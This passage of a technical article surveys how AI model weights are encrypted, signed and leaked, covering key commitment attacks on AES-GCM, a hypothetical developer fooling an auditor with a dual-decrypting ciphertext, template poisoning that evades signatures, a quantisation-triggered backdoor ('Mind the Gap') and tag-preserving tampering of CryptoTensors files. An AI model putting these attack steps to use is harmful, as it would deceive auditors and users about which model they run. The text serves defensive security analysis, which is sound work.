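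If the developer wraps every key, the distributor only has to forward the wrapped keys. This uses standard cryptography. The developer must be available whenever a customer joins, although it can sign a new outer manifest each time without changing the inner one. It must also make sure it has the right public keys. If a dishonest distributor supplied the customer list, it could include its own key under a hospital's name, and the developer would then wrap the content key for the distributor. The developer can prevent this by checking each hospital's certificate or confirming its key through another channel.

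Proxy re-encryption lets the distributor serve new customers without seeing the content key. Matt Blaze, Gerrit Bleumer and Martin Strauss introduced the idea in 1998. The developer wraps the content key once, under its own public key, and gives the distributor a conversion key for each approved customer. The distributor uses the conversion key to turn the wrapped key into one the customer can open.

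The method uses powers of a public number g, in a mathematical setting where nobody can feasibly work out the exponent from the result. The developer's private key is a and the hospital's is b.

1. The developer picks a random number r. It multiplies the content key by g^r and publishes the product along with g^(ar).
2. The distributor has the conversion key b/a. It raises g^(ar) to that power, which gives g^(br).
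3. The hospital raises g^(br) to the power 1/b, which gives g^r. It divides the product by g^r to recover the content key.

The distributor handles g^(ar) and g^(br) but cannot get g^r from them, so the content key stays hidden. The scheme's weaknesses come from the conversion key, b/a. Computing it requires both private keys, so the hospital has to take part. It also works in reverse, converting keys wrapped for the hospital into keys the developer can open. Worse, if the hospital obtains b/a from the distributor, it can divide b by b/a to get the developer's private key, a.

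Giuseppe Ateniese, Kevin Fu, Matthew Green and Susan Hohenberger published an improved version in 2005. In their scheme, the developer can make a conversion key, g^(b/a), from its own private key a and the hospital's public key g^b, and the conversion works in one direction only. If the hospital and distributor cooperate, they can no longer find a, but they can compute g^(1/a), which is enough to open every content key that the developer wrapped for conversion. The scheme was intended for a similar use, in which encrypted files sit on untrusted servers and an access server converts the keys for permitted users without being able to read anything.

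A conversion key works for every package that uses the same developer key pair, so if the developer reuses the pair next year, the distributor can convert next year's content key for a customer who has stopped paying. The developer can prevent this by using a new key pair for each model, but must then issue new conversion keys to the distributor. The SUIT draft does not support proxy re-encryption, so a developer who wanted it would also have to supply the software that opens the package.

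The remaining possibility is an isolated key service, which is a protected chip or separate machine that receives the content key and gives out only wrapped copies of it. The distributor can ask the service to wrap the key for a customer but has no command for extracting it. If the service wrapped the key for anybody, an intruder could obtain it by submitting their own public key, so the service has to check each request against a list that the developer has signed. The developer has to trust the people who built the service and, depending on the hardware, those who run it. Attestation can reduce the need for that trust.

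It seems best for a developer with a few hundred institutional customers to wrap the keys itself. This takes little work, and an intruder at the distributor finds no content key and no service that will wrap one. The other methods are easier to justify when customers join too quickly for the developer to handle each one.

### One ciphertext with two valid contents

Whoever prepares the wrapped keys could give two customers different content keys for the same ciphertext, and the usual authenticated encryption schemes don't guarantee that either customer would get an error. These schemes guarantee only that someone without the key cannot forge a ciphertext, which doesn't cover someone who chooses the keys. *How to Abuse and Fix Authenticated Encryption Without Key Commitment* (Albertini, Duong and colleagues, 2022) describes the missing property, key commitment, as a guarantee that a ciphertext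 decrypts to something valid only under the key that produced it. Designers of authenticated encryption did not generally aim for this property, but product developers relied on it anyway.

One of those products was Facebook Messenger. In its encrypted conversations, Facebook carried files it could not read, much like a model hub distributing encrypted weights. Facebook still wanted users to be able to report abusive files, with proof that the reported file was the one they had received. It called its solution message franking. In 2018, *Fast Message Franking*, by Dodis, Grubbs and colleagues, showed how a sender could get around it.

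To send Bob a picture, Alice encrypted it with AES-GCM and uploaded the ciphertext to Facebook, which gave her an identifier for it. She then sent Bob a short encrypted message containing the identifier, the key and a digest of the ciphertext. If Bob reported the conversation, Facebook's servers received these details, fetched the ciphertext, checked its digest, decrypted it and added the picture to the abuse report. The servers skipped any identifier already in the report because Facebook assumed that each ciphertext decrypted to only one picture.

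Dodis and colleagues made a single ciphertext that decrypted to a kitten under one key and a salamander under another. In the attack, Alice sends Bob the kitten's key and then the salamander's key, with the same identifier both times. Bob sees both pictures. When he reports them, Facebook's servers decrypt the kitten first, treat the second picture as a duplicate and leave it out, so the moderators never see the salamander, which stands in for an abusive image.

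The attack relies on how AES-GCM works. The cipher uses the key and a nonce (a number that should not repeat under the same key) to generate a pad, a long string of random-looking bits, and combines the pad with the plaintext using XOR. Another key gives another pad, so the same ciphertext decrypts to something else. The tag would normally reveal the substitution. For ciphertext blocks C₁ to Cₘ, and with no other data attached, the tag is

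T = C₁·H^(m+1) + C₂·H^m + … + Cₘ·H² + L·H + P

Here L encodes the length of the data, H is a value that AES derives from the key, and P is one it derives from the key and the nonce. Addition means XOR, and multiplication follows the rules of a number system with 2^128 elements. Someone who doesn't know the key can't calculate H or P. Alice chose both keys, so she knows H₁ and P₁ for one key and H₂ and P₂ for the other. She fixes every ciphertext block except the last and adds up all the known terms, which gives S₁ under the first key and S₂ under the second. The two tags are equal if

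Cₘ = (S₁ + S₂) / (H₁² + H₂²)

She puts that block at the end of the ciphertext, and the tag is now valid under both keys. Dodis and colleagues could do this in about 45 seconds with an unoptimised program. Grubbs, Lu and Ristenpart had already found in 2017 that two messages could share a GCM tag, but their method produced different ciphertexts, so Facebook's digests of them would have differed. In the 2018 attack, both messages have the same ciphertext and therefore the same digest.

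With ordinary files, one of the two decryptions would be noise. To get two working pictures, Dodis and colleagues used image formats that allow some useless data. JPEG viewers ignore comments in the file, and BMP viewers ignore anything after the stated end of the picture. They put the encrypted kitten where the JPEG has a comment and the encrypted salamander after the end of the BMP, so only the first few bytes had to be valid in both files. About one nonce in four billion worked for the first four bytes, and finding one took roughly three hours on an ordinary quad-core computer. They estimated that searching for suitable keys instead would have needed only about 131,000 (2^17) encryptions.

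Facebook paid the researchers a reward and changed how its servers removed duplicates. It kept AES-GCM for attachments, because replacing the cipher would have required updating every user's app while maintaining compatibility with old versions. Dodis and colleagues considered this fix fragile, since a later change to the app or the servers could bring the problem back.

The weakness extends beyond pictures and AES-GCM. Albertini and colleagues built a tool that makes double-meaning ciphertexts from PDF documents, Windows programs and DICOM files, the standard format for medical scans. The three applications they attacked included envelope encryption, which uses wrapped content keys as encrypted model packages do. *Context Discovery and Commitment Attacks*, by Menda, Len and colleagues, extended such attacks to other established schemes, including CCM, EAX and SIV. Replacing AES-GCM with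 another standard cipher may therefore not solve the problem.

### An auditor and a customer with different models

*Hunting Invisible Salamanders* (Grubbs, 2020) lists attacks that are possible when encryption lacks key commitment. In one, recipients decrypt the same ciphertext to different plaintexts. A dishonest developer could use this attack to pass an audit with one model while selling a different one, for example to a hospital, that would fail a safety test.

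1. The developer prepares a safe model and the model it really wants to sell, and chooses a content key for each.
2. It builds one ciphertext that opens as the safe model under one key and as the unsafe model under the other.
3. It wraps the first key for the auditor and the second for the hospital. It signs a manifest with both wrapped keys and the ciphertext digest.
4. The hub checks the signature and the digest, and both are correct.
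5. The auditor decrypts the safe model, tests it, and issues a certificate that identifies the package by its ciphertext digest.
6. The hospital downloads the same file, finds the same digest on the certificate, and decrypts the unsafe model.

The hub can't detect the trick by looking at the wrapped keys, because the auditor's and hospital's wrapped keys would look different even if they contained the same content key. Comparing the auditor's and hospital's ciphertext files wouldn't reveal it either, because the files are identical. If the developer had instead sent them two different encrypted files, comparing the digests would have exposed it.

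This example is hypothetical. Dodis and colleagues demonstrated the attack on images, and Albertini and colleagues name formats for documents, programs and medical scans, but not weight files. A developer would face at least two obstacles. The ciphertext needs room for both models, because bytes that are meaningful under one key are mostly noise under the other. Two 65-gigabyte models would need a file of about 130 gigabytes, and an auditor might ask why the file was twice as large as the model required. The developer would also have to put the noise where the loading program will ignore it. A strict file format could forbid unused space, but the developer might disguise the noise as an extra block of weights that the model never uses. These obstacles don't make the ciphertext digest reliable, because the developer may have the time and motive to overcome them.

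A distributor could try the same substitution if it prepared both the ciphertext and the wrapped keys. In the two-layer design, the substitution would fail as long as the auditor and the hospital compared their decrypted weights with the developer's inner manifest. It would succeed if the hospital's software checked only the tag, as the draft's decision chart allows in some cases.

### Committing encryption or a signed plaintext digest

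With a key-committing scheme, only one content key can open the auditor's ciphertext. If the hospital can open the same ciphertext, it must have the same key and therefore the same model. The certificate can then safely refer to the ciphertext digest.

Albertini and colleagues propose two ways to add this property to existing schemes. The general method adds a short value, a commitment to the key, which the recipient can check against the key it has unwrapped. A simpler modification works for AES-GCM and for ChaCha20-Poly1305, another widely used cipher, but cryptographers have to analyse it separately for each scheme. There are now enough alternatives that *The Landscape of Committing Authenticated Encryption*, by Bellare, Hoang and Wu, proposes a survey comparing their security and other properties. Some commit only to the key, while others commit to all the inputs of the encryption.

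Speed was an early objection. Dodis and colleagues proved that no scheme can achieve their type of commitment, a short value that fixes the message itself, with only one call per block to a cipher such as AES under a small fixed set of keys. They instead built a hash-based scheme that needs only one pass over the data. An encrypted model does not need this stronger form of commitment if the manifest already fixes the whole ciphertext. Cryptographers have since found ways to commit to the key by adding only one hash of a short string, however long the file is, which is negligible extra work for a file of tens of gigabytes.

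A signed plaintext digest works with the cipher the developer already uses. After decrypting, the auditor and the hospital each hash the weights and compare the result with the digest in the developer's manifest. If they have the same manifest and both comparisons succeed, they have the same weights.

The developer could still sign two manifests for one ciphertext, each with a different plaintext digest, and send one to the auditor and the other to the hospital. The auditor's and hospital's checks would both pass. The auditor should therefore write the plaintext digest of the tested weights on the certificate, and the hospital should check the digest of its decrypted weights against both the certificate and the manifest.

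The hub cannot make this comparison for them. It can refuse packages whose manifests lack a plaintext digest or name a cipher without key commitment, but it cannot tell whether the digest is right or whether the developer used the named cipher. The recipient's software has to enforce both. It should accept only the committing scheme it expects, and it should finish hashing the decrypted weights and check the digest before it lets anyone run the model. For firmware, Tschofenig and colleagues describe a "dummy" decryption that checks the new file without replacing the installed version. The device decrypts the file piece by piece, hashes the pieces as it goes and discards them, and installs the firmware only if the final digest matches.

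Publishing a plaintext digest reveals a little information. Anyone who already has a copy of some weights can hash them and learn whether the package contains exactly those weights, and a hub can tell when two differently encrypted packages contain the same weights. A developer that objects to this can encrypt the digest for the recipients and auditors, as long as its signature covers the encrypted digest and each of them checks the digest after decrypting it.

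## 2023 to 2025: leaked weights and signed models

Key commitment and signed plaintext digests protect recipients from getting the wrong model, but they don't protect the developer if an approved recipient publishes the decrypted weights. An approved recipient probably leaked Meta's LLaMA in March 2023, and one did leak a Mistral model known as Miqu in January 2024.

### LLaMA and Miqu

Meta announced the language model LLaMA in late February 2023 and offered the weights only to selected applicants. CyberScoop reported that Meta decided on each application individually, and VICE reported that it accepted researchers, government officials and members of civil society. On 3 March, about a week after applications opened, someone posted the model as a torrent on the message board 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. People who download a torrent also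 share the files with others, so Meta had no single server to shut down. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's own LLaMA page on the code-sharing site GitHub, which Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* describes as a joke about the application form.

Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers. Futurism concluded that someone with early access was most likely responsible. No public report seems to name this person or mention a watermark that identified them.

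The Miqu files also first appeared on 4chan. The Decoder reported that in most early tests the model matched or beat Mixtral, the strongest open model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that Miqu was an old Mistral model based on Meta's Llama 2. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, he blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers". He added that the leaked copy was watermarked and quantised (stored with fewer bits per weight to save space).

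Mensch did not say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the employee. In a discussion titled *Might consider attribution* on the leaked model's Hugging Face page, users urged him to release the full-precision weights as well, and one guessed that the uploader had only the quantised file.

Encrypted delivery would not have stopped an approved recipient from leaking the weights in either case. A watermark can't stop a leak either, but it may show whose copy was leaked.

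### A different watermark for each customer

Mensch did not explain how Mistral's watermark worked, but a simple scheme shows the principle. The developer picks 1,000 weights and, in each customer's copy, raises some slightly and lowers the others slightly, following a different secret random pattern for each customer. When a copy leaks, the developer compares it with the original weights and counts how many of the changes fit each customer's pattern. All 1,000 fit the pattern of the customer whose copy leaked, while about 500, and very rarely more than 550, fit any other customer's pattern by chance.

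Quantisation rounds the weights, which removes some of the marks. Even if it scrambled 600 of them, the source's pattern would still match on about 700 and stand out clearly. If two customers averaged their copies, they would cancel the marks only where their patterns differed, in about half the positions. A larger group could hide its members better, and traitor tracing has the same difficulty with pooled keys.

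Watermarks do not fit easily with the packages described so far. If every customer's weights are different, the developer can't give everyone the same ciphertext. It could put the marked weights in a small file for each customer, with a separate content key, and give everyone the same encrypted file for the rest. But each customer's model would still have its own plaintext digest, so an auditor's certificate for another customer's copy would not match the hospital's. The auditor would have to examine the marked part of each copy or take the developer's word that the marks are harmless.

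A watermark also identifies a copy and not a person. If a hospital's copy leaks, the culprit could be an employee or an intruder.

### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cites both leaks. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. The report draws on interviews with more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It defines five security levels by the attackers a system should be able to withstand.

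| Level | Attackers | Some of the measures for protecting weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption where practical, access controls and logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, keys in a key management system, monitoring of all copies |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Centralised storage, and software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying harder |
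| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing, and hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network |

Confidential computing processes data in a hardware-isolated area of a processor that is meant to be unreadable to the machine's operator. The experts largely agreed that it was the right next step for protecting weights, but RAND judged that it was not ready for production in mid-2024. RAND also concluded that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

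RAND lists 38 ways of stealing weights, in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- using stolen or guessed credentials
- breaking the access control system
- getting around the main security system altogether
- attacks specific to AI, such as training an imitation on the model's answers
- eavesdropping and other unusual routes into data or networks
- physical access
- attacks through suppliers
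- recruiting or pressuring people

Several of these bear directly on distribution. Attackers can get around the main security system by finding a second, less secure copy of the weights, and a developer that distributes its model deliberately creates such copies. The list also includes recruiting or pressuring people who have approved access.

RAND therefore advises developers to keep all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, which it calls a prerequisite for many other protections. It also recommends reducing the number of people with access. Some of the experts thought weights could not be secure unless this number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut was unnecessary or impractical. For transport, the SL2 measures rule out public channels as well as unencrypted ones. Read literally, that would exclude even an encrypted package on a public hub.

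### The case against distributing weights

OpenAI told VentureBeat that it gives outsiders access to its most capable models through an API so that the weights and source code "remain controlled". Customers send questions to OpenAI's servers and get back only the answers.

RAND's cost estimates help to explain this caution. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million training GPT-4. Someone with stolen weights would avoid such costs. They would need only the model's architecture, which they might infer from the weights, and computing power, which RAND estimated would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). They could then use the model without restrictions or monitoring, and the developer could not cut off their access the way it can block an abusive API customer.

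Central storage also makes it possible to limit outgoing data, which slows a thief considerably because frontier models can take up terabytes. At one megabyte per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than eleven days. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits very useful, while others doubted that they would work or that legitimate users could tolerate them. The limit could not apply to deliveries to customers who run the model on their own machines, because they have to receive the whole file.

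Later proposals go further. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, calls for a national effort to reach SL5, the highest level. An industry task force founded in March 2025 has since begun to write detailed requirements. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is meant to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029. It would confine the most sensitive weights to "weight enclaves", each in a single building, on a network with no outside connections. Physical limits on bandwidth would prevent anyone from sending the weights out even if other defences failed.

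The draft allows developers to move weights between enclaves on encrypted physical media, so a courier could still carry the weights without being able to read them. But both enclaves would have to meet the full standard, and few customers could meet it. Thiergart and colleagues expect the main users to be companies close to automating AI research, whose models may be worth more to them used internally than sold.

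In a follow-up report, RAND defined similar levels for algorithmic insights, the knowledge of how to build better models. It found these insights harder to protect than weights because they are spread across an organisation. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among security priorities and a tamper-resistant hardware module for holding weights eighth.

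The argument against distribution is strongest for models that could do serious harm in the wrong hands. RAND limits its advice to weights that are critical to secure. The developer of a specialised model for a hospital may reasonably accept the risk of a leak to win a customer that can't send patient records to an API.

### How Sigstore signs a model

When developers publish their weights openly, users still need to know which copies are genuine. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a standard format for this purpose. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signature stored in a separate file, so the developer does not have to repackage anything.

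Google recommends signing with Sigstore because ordinary developers do not want to look after long-lived keys. The procedure is as follows:

1. The signing tool hashes every file in the model's folder, including the weights and the configuration files, and lists the digests in one manifest.
2. It creates a key pair for this signature only.
3. The developer logs in to an identity provider, such as Google or GitHub, which issues a token confirming the account.
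4. Sigstore's certification authority checks the token and issues a certificate that links the new public key to the account. The certificate expires after about ten minutes.
5. The tool signs the manifest and discards the private key.
6. It records the signature in a public transparency log called Rekor. It then saves the signature, the certificate and the log's confirmation in a small file, which the developer publishes with the model.

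To verify the model, a user tells the tool which account and identity provider to expect. The tool checks that the certificate names them and comes from Sigstore's authority, that the signature is valid, and that Rekor recorded it before the certificate expired. Because of this record, the signature can still be verified years after its ten-minute certificate expires. The tool then hashes the downloaded files and compares the hashes with the manifest. The user needs to get the right account name from a reliable source, because an impostor who uploads a fake model can also put a false name on its page.

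Once the key is discarded, no one can steal it, but someone who takes over the developer's account can still get a new certificate. The log is meant to expose this by letting developers watch for signatures in their name that they did not make. Its operator arranges the entries in a tree of hashes, in which each digest covers the two below it, so changing an old entry would change the digest at the top. Proving that a log of a million entries contains a particular one takes about 20 digests.

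Google also claims that the log makes "split-view" attacks, in which different users get different models, impossible, but this is too strong. A dishonest developer could still give an auditor and a hospital different signed manifests, as in the earlier example, and record both signatures. An auditor who searched the log might notice the second signature and ask about it, but the log wouldn't stop the hospital from installing that model.

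OMS also accepts ordinary certificates and keys, and *model-signing 1.1.1*, a later version of the signing tool, supports keys held in hardware devices. Developers who choose these methods must protect the key themselves and don't automatically get a public log entry. Some may prefer not to have an entry, because it reveals who signed something and when. A private Sigstore service would also avoid that disclosure.

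Since OMS works with any file format, a developer could use it to sign encrypted weights, and a hub could check the ciphertext against the digests in the manifest. The 2025 specification deferred support for custom manifest fields, so the developer would have to put the plaintext digest in a separate signed file.

### Who signs and who checks

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, and NGC was the first major hub to do this. Signed models have a badge on their page. Users verify Meta's Llama 3.1, one of NVIDIA's examples, with NVIDIA's certificate. The signature is evidence that NVIDIA published this copy, but users have to trust that NVIDIA obtained the right files from Meta. Users following NVIDIA's instructions also download the model, the signature and the certificate from NVIDIA's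 own service. An attacker who controlled that service could replace all three without the user detecting it, unless the user already had the genuine certificate.

OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's hub, Kaggle, has also integrated OMS. However, HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the standard, described NVIDIA and Kaggle as still adopting it. IBM signs its Granite models. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found that Hugging Face, the largest open hub, supported signing only for individual changes to a model's files, and found no stated policy on signing.

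Even developers who sign their models often leave some files unsigned. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that uses templates, the text that software puts around a user's message before passing it to the model. Open hubs commonly treat templates as code that people may edit, so signatures often cover only the weights. An attacker can then edit the template to change how the model responds without invalidating the signature. Signing the whole release and verifying all of it when the model runs prevents the attack.

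There appears to be no published figure for how many model downloads are verified. Google wants a model checked when a developer uploads it to a hub, when a company chooses it for an application, and before anyone trains it further. Kliukovkin (2026) reports in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that checking at the point of use is still a manual task.

Kliukovkin examined KServe, a widely used system for running models on clusters of computers. Many clusters verify the signatures on ordinary software before starting it, but in KServe a separate component usually downloads the weights after those checks. The checks therefore cover only the model's address, and the files at that address may change. Red Hat distributes an add-on that can verify a model once it is on disk, but only for programs that the cluster's operator has marked for checking.

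Kliukovkin has proposed that the component that downloads the model also verify its signature. In his tests, hashing the files as they arrived added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while hashing them in a separate pass afterwards added up to 53%, because the computer had to read everything again. The proposal was still under review when he wrote. KServe could already decrypt encrypted models in the same component, but decryption alone does not establish who made the model.

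A check during download also can't detect later changes. Another program with access to the folder could alter the weights, and the model server may reload them without a new check if it restarts.

### Signed weights and quantised copies

Many people who run models on their own computers use quantised copies made by someone other than the developer. The developer's signature does not cover these files, since quantisation changes almost every byte. The person who made the copy can sign it, but could also sign a copy with a hidden backdoor. To confirm that a copy came from the signed weights, someone has to repeat the quantisation and compare the digests.

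Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common format for quantised models. None recorded everything needed to repeat the quantisation. The format has no field for some details that can change the result, such as which compiler built the quantisation program. Some processors multiply and add in one step and round once, while others round after each operation. This tiny difference can make the program choose a different scale for a block of weights, and then the digests no longer match.

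These copies can sometimes be reproduced. Liu and Tsai tried eight files from four repositories that published unusually good information, but could reproduce only one from that information alone. After they added a compiler setting and the precision used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven on a standard Intel-type processor. With recent software, turning off the combined multiply-and-add step gave identical results across the machines they tested, except in some blocks containing only zeros, and barely affected the model's quality.

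Independent quantisers could not work with encrypted weights unless the developer gave them a key. Otherwise, the developer would have to make and sign each quantised version itself, which would also remove the doubt about where it came from. A hospital that decrypted the full weights and quantised them for its own machines would, like today's users, have a file that no signature covers.

Signing alone does not keep weights secret, and a faithful copy can still be harmful. Liu and Tsai point to an attack called *Mind the Gap*, in which a developer trains weights that behave well at full precision but badly once quantised. The signature on the original is valid, and repeating the quantisation produces exactly the file that users run. An auditor who tested only the full-precision weights would miss the problem, so auditors need to test the quantised version.

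## December 2025: a file format for encrypted weights

Signing a model does not hide its weights. In December 2025, Zhu and colleagues proposed CryptoTensors, which adds encryption to a format that many developers already use. They considered earlier encrypted formats too closely tied to particular software. Intel's OpenVINO and Microsoft's Windows ML run encrypted models only in certain formats and with their own programs. Tensorizer, from the cloud company CoreWeave, encrypts weights in chunks that cloud servers can load quickly, but it has its own format and limited key management.

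### Safetensors with four extra fields

That format is Safetensors, which Hugging Face introduced because weight files for PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, could run hidden code when someone opened them. A Safetensors file contains only data. It begins with a readable header that lists every tensor (a table of weights) with its name, shape, number format and position in the file. The weights follow in the body. Software can read the header first and then load only the tensors it needs.

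CryptoTensors keeps this layout and encrypts the body. The developer's software does the following:

1. It generates a random content key for each tensor and encrypts the tensor with it, for example using AES-GCM.
2. It wraps all the content keys under a single wrapping key, which Zhu and colleagues call the master key.
3. It adds the wrapped keys and the encryption tags to the header, along with the developer's conditions for using the model.
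4. It signs the header.

The header gains four fields:

- Key information identifies the master key and the signing key, and may give a file, web address or key broker where the loading software can find them.
- Encryption details contain each tensor's wrapped content key, nonces and tag.
- The policy contains access rules, written in a language called Rego. The recipient's software evaluates some of them, and a key broker evaluates the others.
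- The signature covers the rest of the header.

Because the tags go in the header, an encrypted tensor takes up the same space in the body as the original, and the tensors' positions there don't change. Encryption adds about 0.25 kilobytes per tensor, or 178 kilobytes for the 707 tensors of Qwen3-32B. CryptoTensors wraps content keys with a random nonce, so wrapping the same key twice produces different output, unlike with AES Key Wrap.

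An open-source library, also named CryptoTensors, implements the idea. According to its documentation, a second version of the format splits each tensor into chunks, normally 2 MiB each, and gives each chunk its own tag.

### How the software opens a file

Zhu and colleagues describe loading as follows:

1. The loader reads the header and looks for the key information. If there is none, it treats the file as ordinary Safetensors.
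2. It uses the key information to find the developer's public key, and checks the signature on the header.
3. It evaluates the local part of the policy, which may require a particular device or an attestation report.
4. It gets the master key. If a key broker holds the key, the loader sends it the header and evidence about the machine. The broker checks the signature and the remote part of the policy before it releases the key.
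5. When a program first uses a tensor, the loader unwraps the content key, decrypts the tensor and checks the tag. It keeps the decrypted tensor in memory for later use.

An attacker who controls a download site could exploit the first step by replacing the encrypted file with an ordinary Safetensors file containing different weights. The loader would find no key information and open the file without checking any signature. A recipient that expects an encrypted model therefore needs software that refuses anything else.

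The second step is safe only if the recipient already knows whose key to expect. Otherwise, a forger could sign a header and point the loader to the forger's own public key. The library lets the recipient supply the developer's public key directly, which avoids the problem.

The local policy offers little protection against a recipient who already has the master key and can change the software that evaluates the policy. In version 0.2.3 of the CryptoTensors library, the loader also gives the policy an empty input, so the rules receive no information about the machine. The remote policy is harder to evade because the recipient does not control the key broker.

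### Tests on six Qwen3 models

Zhu and colleagues tested a prototype on six Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights. They used a server with 512 gigabytes of memory and an ordinary hard disk, and averaged 20 runs for each benchmark. They tested both PyTorch and NumPy, a general Python library for numerical work. The table gives times for the 32-billion-weight model, including the time to load it into Transformers and vLLM, two common programs for running language models.

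| Operation | Ordinary Safetensors | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|
| Save with PyTorch | 77 seconds | 150 seconds |
| Save with NumPy | 76 seconds | 139 seconds |
| Load with PyTorch | 1.6 seconds | 95 seconds |
| Load with NumPy | 41 seconds | 95 seconds |
| Load into Transformers | 21 seconds | 108 seconds |
| Load into vLLM | 7.6 seconds | 112 seconds |

Most of the extra time went on copying data. When Zhu and colleagues timed the loading of one 300 MiB tensor in PyTorch, decryption took 0.06 of the 0.41 seconds. The prototype spent 0.19 seconds copying the encrypted data into a buffer and 0.17 seconds turning the result into a Python object. If the whole model followed the same proportions, decryption would account for about 13 of the 95 seconds. When saving, the prototype first copied each tensor so that encryption wouldn't overwrite the original, and the copying took more than three times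 as long as the encryption.

PyTorch took only 1.6 seconds with ordinary Safetensors because this combination avoids these copies. The operating system makes the file available as if it were already in the program's memory, and PyTorch reads the weights where they are. Zhu and colleagues had PyTorch add up every tensor to ensure that it read them all. With NumPy, ordinary Safetensors makes a second copy, which is why loading was slower and memory use peaked at about 123,000 MiB, compared with 62,000 for PyTorch. Encrypted loading needed about 186,000 MiB with either library.

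The baseline also can't include reading the file from disk. Loading 65 gigabytes in 1.6 seconds requires reading about 41 gigabytes per second, and a hard disk reads only a few hundred megabytes per second. The file must already have been in the server's memory. On a machine that had just started, reading the file from disk would take several minutes, and encryption would make a much smaller relative difference.

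Loading happens once, and encryption had little effect on speed after that. The 32-billion-weight model produced 43.1 tokens per second in vLLM from an ordinary file and 42.9 from an encrypted one. Since these tests, the library has started decrypting chunks in parallel and, with recent versions of Python, passing the result to PyTorch or NumPy without copying it again, so the published loading times are probably too high for the current version.

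### What the header reveals

Anyone who stores a CryptoTensors file can read its header. The tensor names usually identify the parts of the model and the number of layers, and the shapes give the exact number of weights. One tensor in the tests had 151,936 rows and 1,024 columns. In a language model, a table of this kind usually has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number used to represent a token. An intermediary could look for the same dimensions in published models and probably find the one the developer started from.

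If the developer encrypts only some tensors, the header also shows which ones. An intermediary may reasonably guess that these are the tensors the developer changed. The key information can include the address of a key server, and the policy may name approved hardware or customers.

These details may not matter much for a hospital model adapted from an open one, but they matter more for a developer whose architecture is secret. RAND assumed that someone who stole weights might have to work out the architecture from them, but people who can't decrypt anything can still read much of it in a CryptoTensors header.

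Zhu and colleagues leave the header readable so that hubs can index the model and existing software can find its tensors. They argue that encrypting the header would mean decrypting the whole model before use. This is true if the developer encrypts the file as a single unit. If the header is encrypted separately, a loader could decrypt it first, since it is tiny compared with the weights, and then load tensors one at a time. The main drawback would be losing compatibility with hubs and existing tools. Unity's *Encrypt a model*, a guide for game developers, shows how to encrypt the model's description as well as its weights.

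Compatibility also has a drawback. Ordinary Safetensors software can open a CryptoTensors file, but it doesn't recognize the encryption and loads the ciphertext as if it were weights. The user may see no error, only nonsense output from the model.

### What a hub can verify

A hub with the developer's public key can check the header's signature. This proves that the developer signed the tensor names, shapes, wrapped keys, policy and tags. It doesn't prove that the encrypted body is the right one, because the header contains no ciphertext digest. The tags depend on the body, but the hub would need the content keys to check them.

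If someone replaced the whole body with random bytes of the same length, the hub's check would still pass. A recipient would find the problem when decryption failed, perhaps after downloading tens of gigabytes. CryptoTensors therefore keeps the model secret from an intermediary but lets the intermediary verify only a small fraction of the file.

Recipients can check the tags, and the developer's signature covers those tags, but this doesn't fully protect them from one another. All recipients of a file have the same content keys, and someone who knows an AES-GCM key can change the ciphertext without changing the tag. The formula for the tag, given earlier in connection with Facebook's message franking, multiplies the first ciphertext block C₁ by H^(m+1) and the last block Cₘ by H², where m is the number of blocks and H is a value derived from the key. Suppose a dishonest recipient changes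 C₁ to C₁ + Δ. It can cancel the effect on the tag by also changing the last block:

Cₘ → Cₘ + Δ·H^(m−1)

The two changes add the same amount to the tag formula, where addition means XOR, so they cancel out. The tag, the header and the developer's signature all remain valid. The last block decrypts to noise, but it holds only eight weights in a 16-bit model, and the attacker could try different changes until those eight were harmless. With the chunked format, the attacker has to corrupt one such block in every chunk it alters. It would also need to get the altered file to other recipients, for instance by breaking into the hub.

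Tensors that the developer leaves unencrypted have even less protection. Encrypting only some tensors is faster than encrypting them all. In a test on Qwen3-8B, encrypting a random 10% of tensors made saving the model take about 5% longer than with no encryption. The signed header gives only an unencrypted tensor's name, shape, number format and position. The tensor has no tag, so anyone can change its weights without detection. The experiments measured only time and memory, so they don't show how easily an attacker could train replacements for the encrypted tensors.

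| Change to the file | Can the hub detect it? | Can the recipient's software detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the header | Yes | Yes |
| Someone without the key alters an encrypted tensor | No | Yes, when it decrypts the tensor |
| Another recipient alters an encrypted tensor and keeps the tag | No | No |
| Anyone alters an unencrypted tensor in a partly encrypted file | No | No |
| Someone substitutes an ordinary Safetensors file | Yes, if it expects an encrypted file | Only if it insists on encryption |

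The developer can fix most of this by signing the finished file with OMS, which gives the hub and the recipients a signed digest of the entire file, including the encrypted body and any unencrypted tensors. The developer can also add a plaintext digest to the header, since Safetensors allows extra text fields there and the CryptoTensors signature covers them. The standard loader would not check the plaintext digest, so recipients would need additional software.

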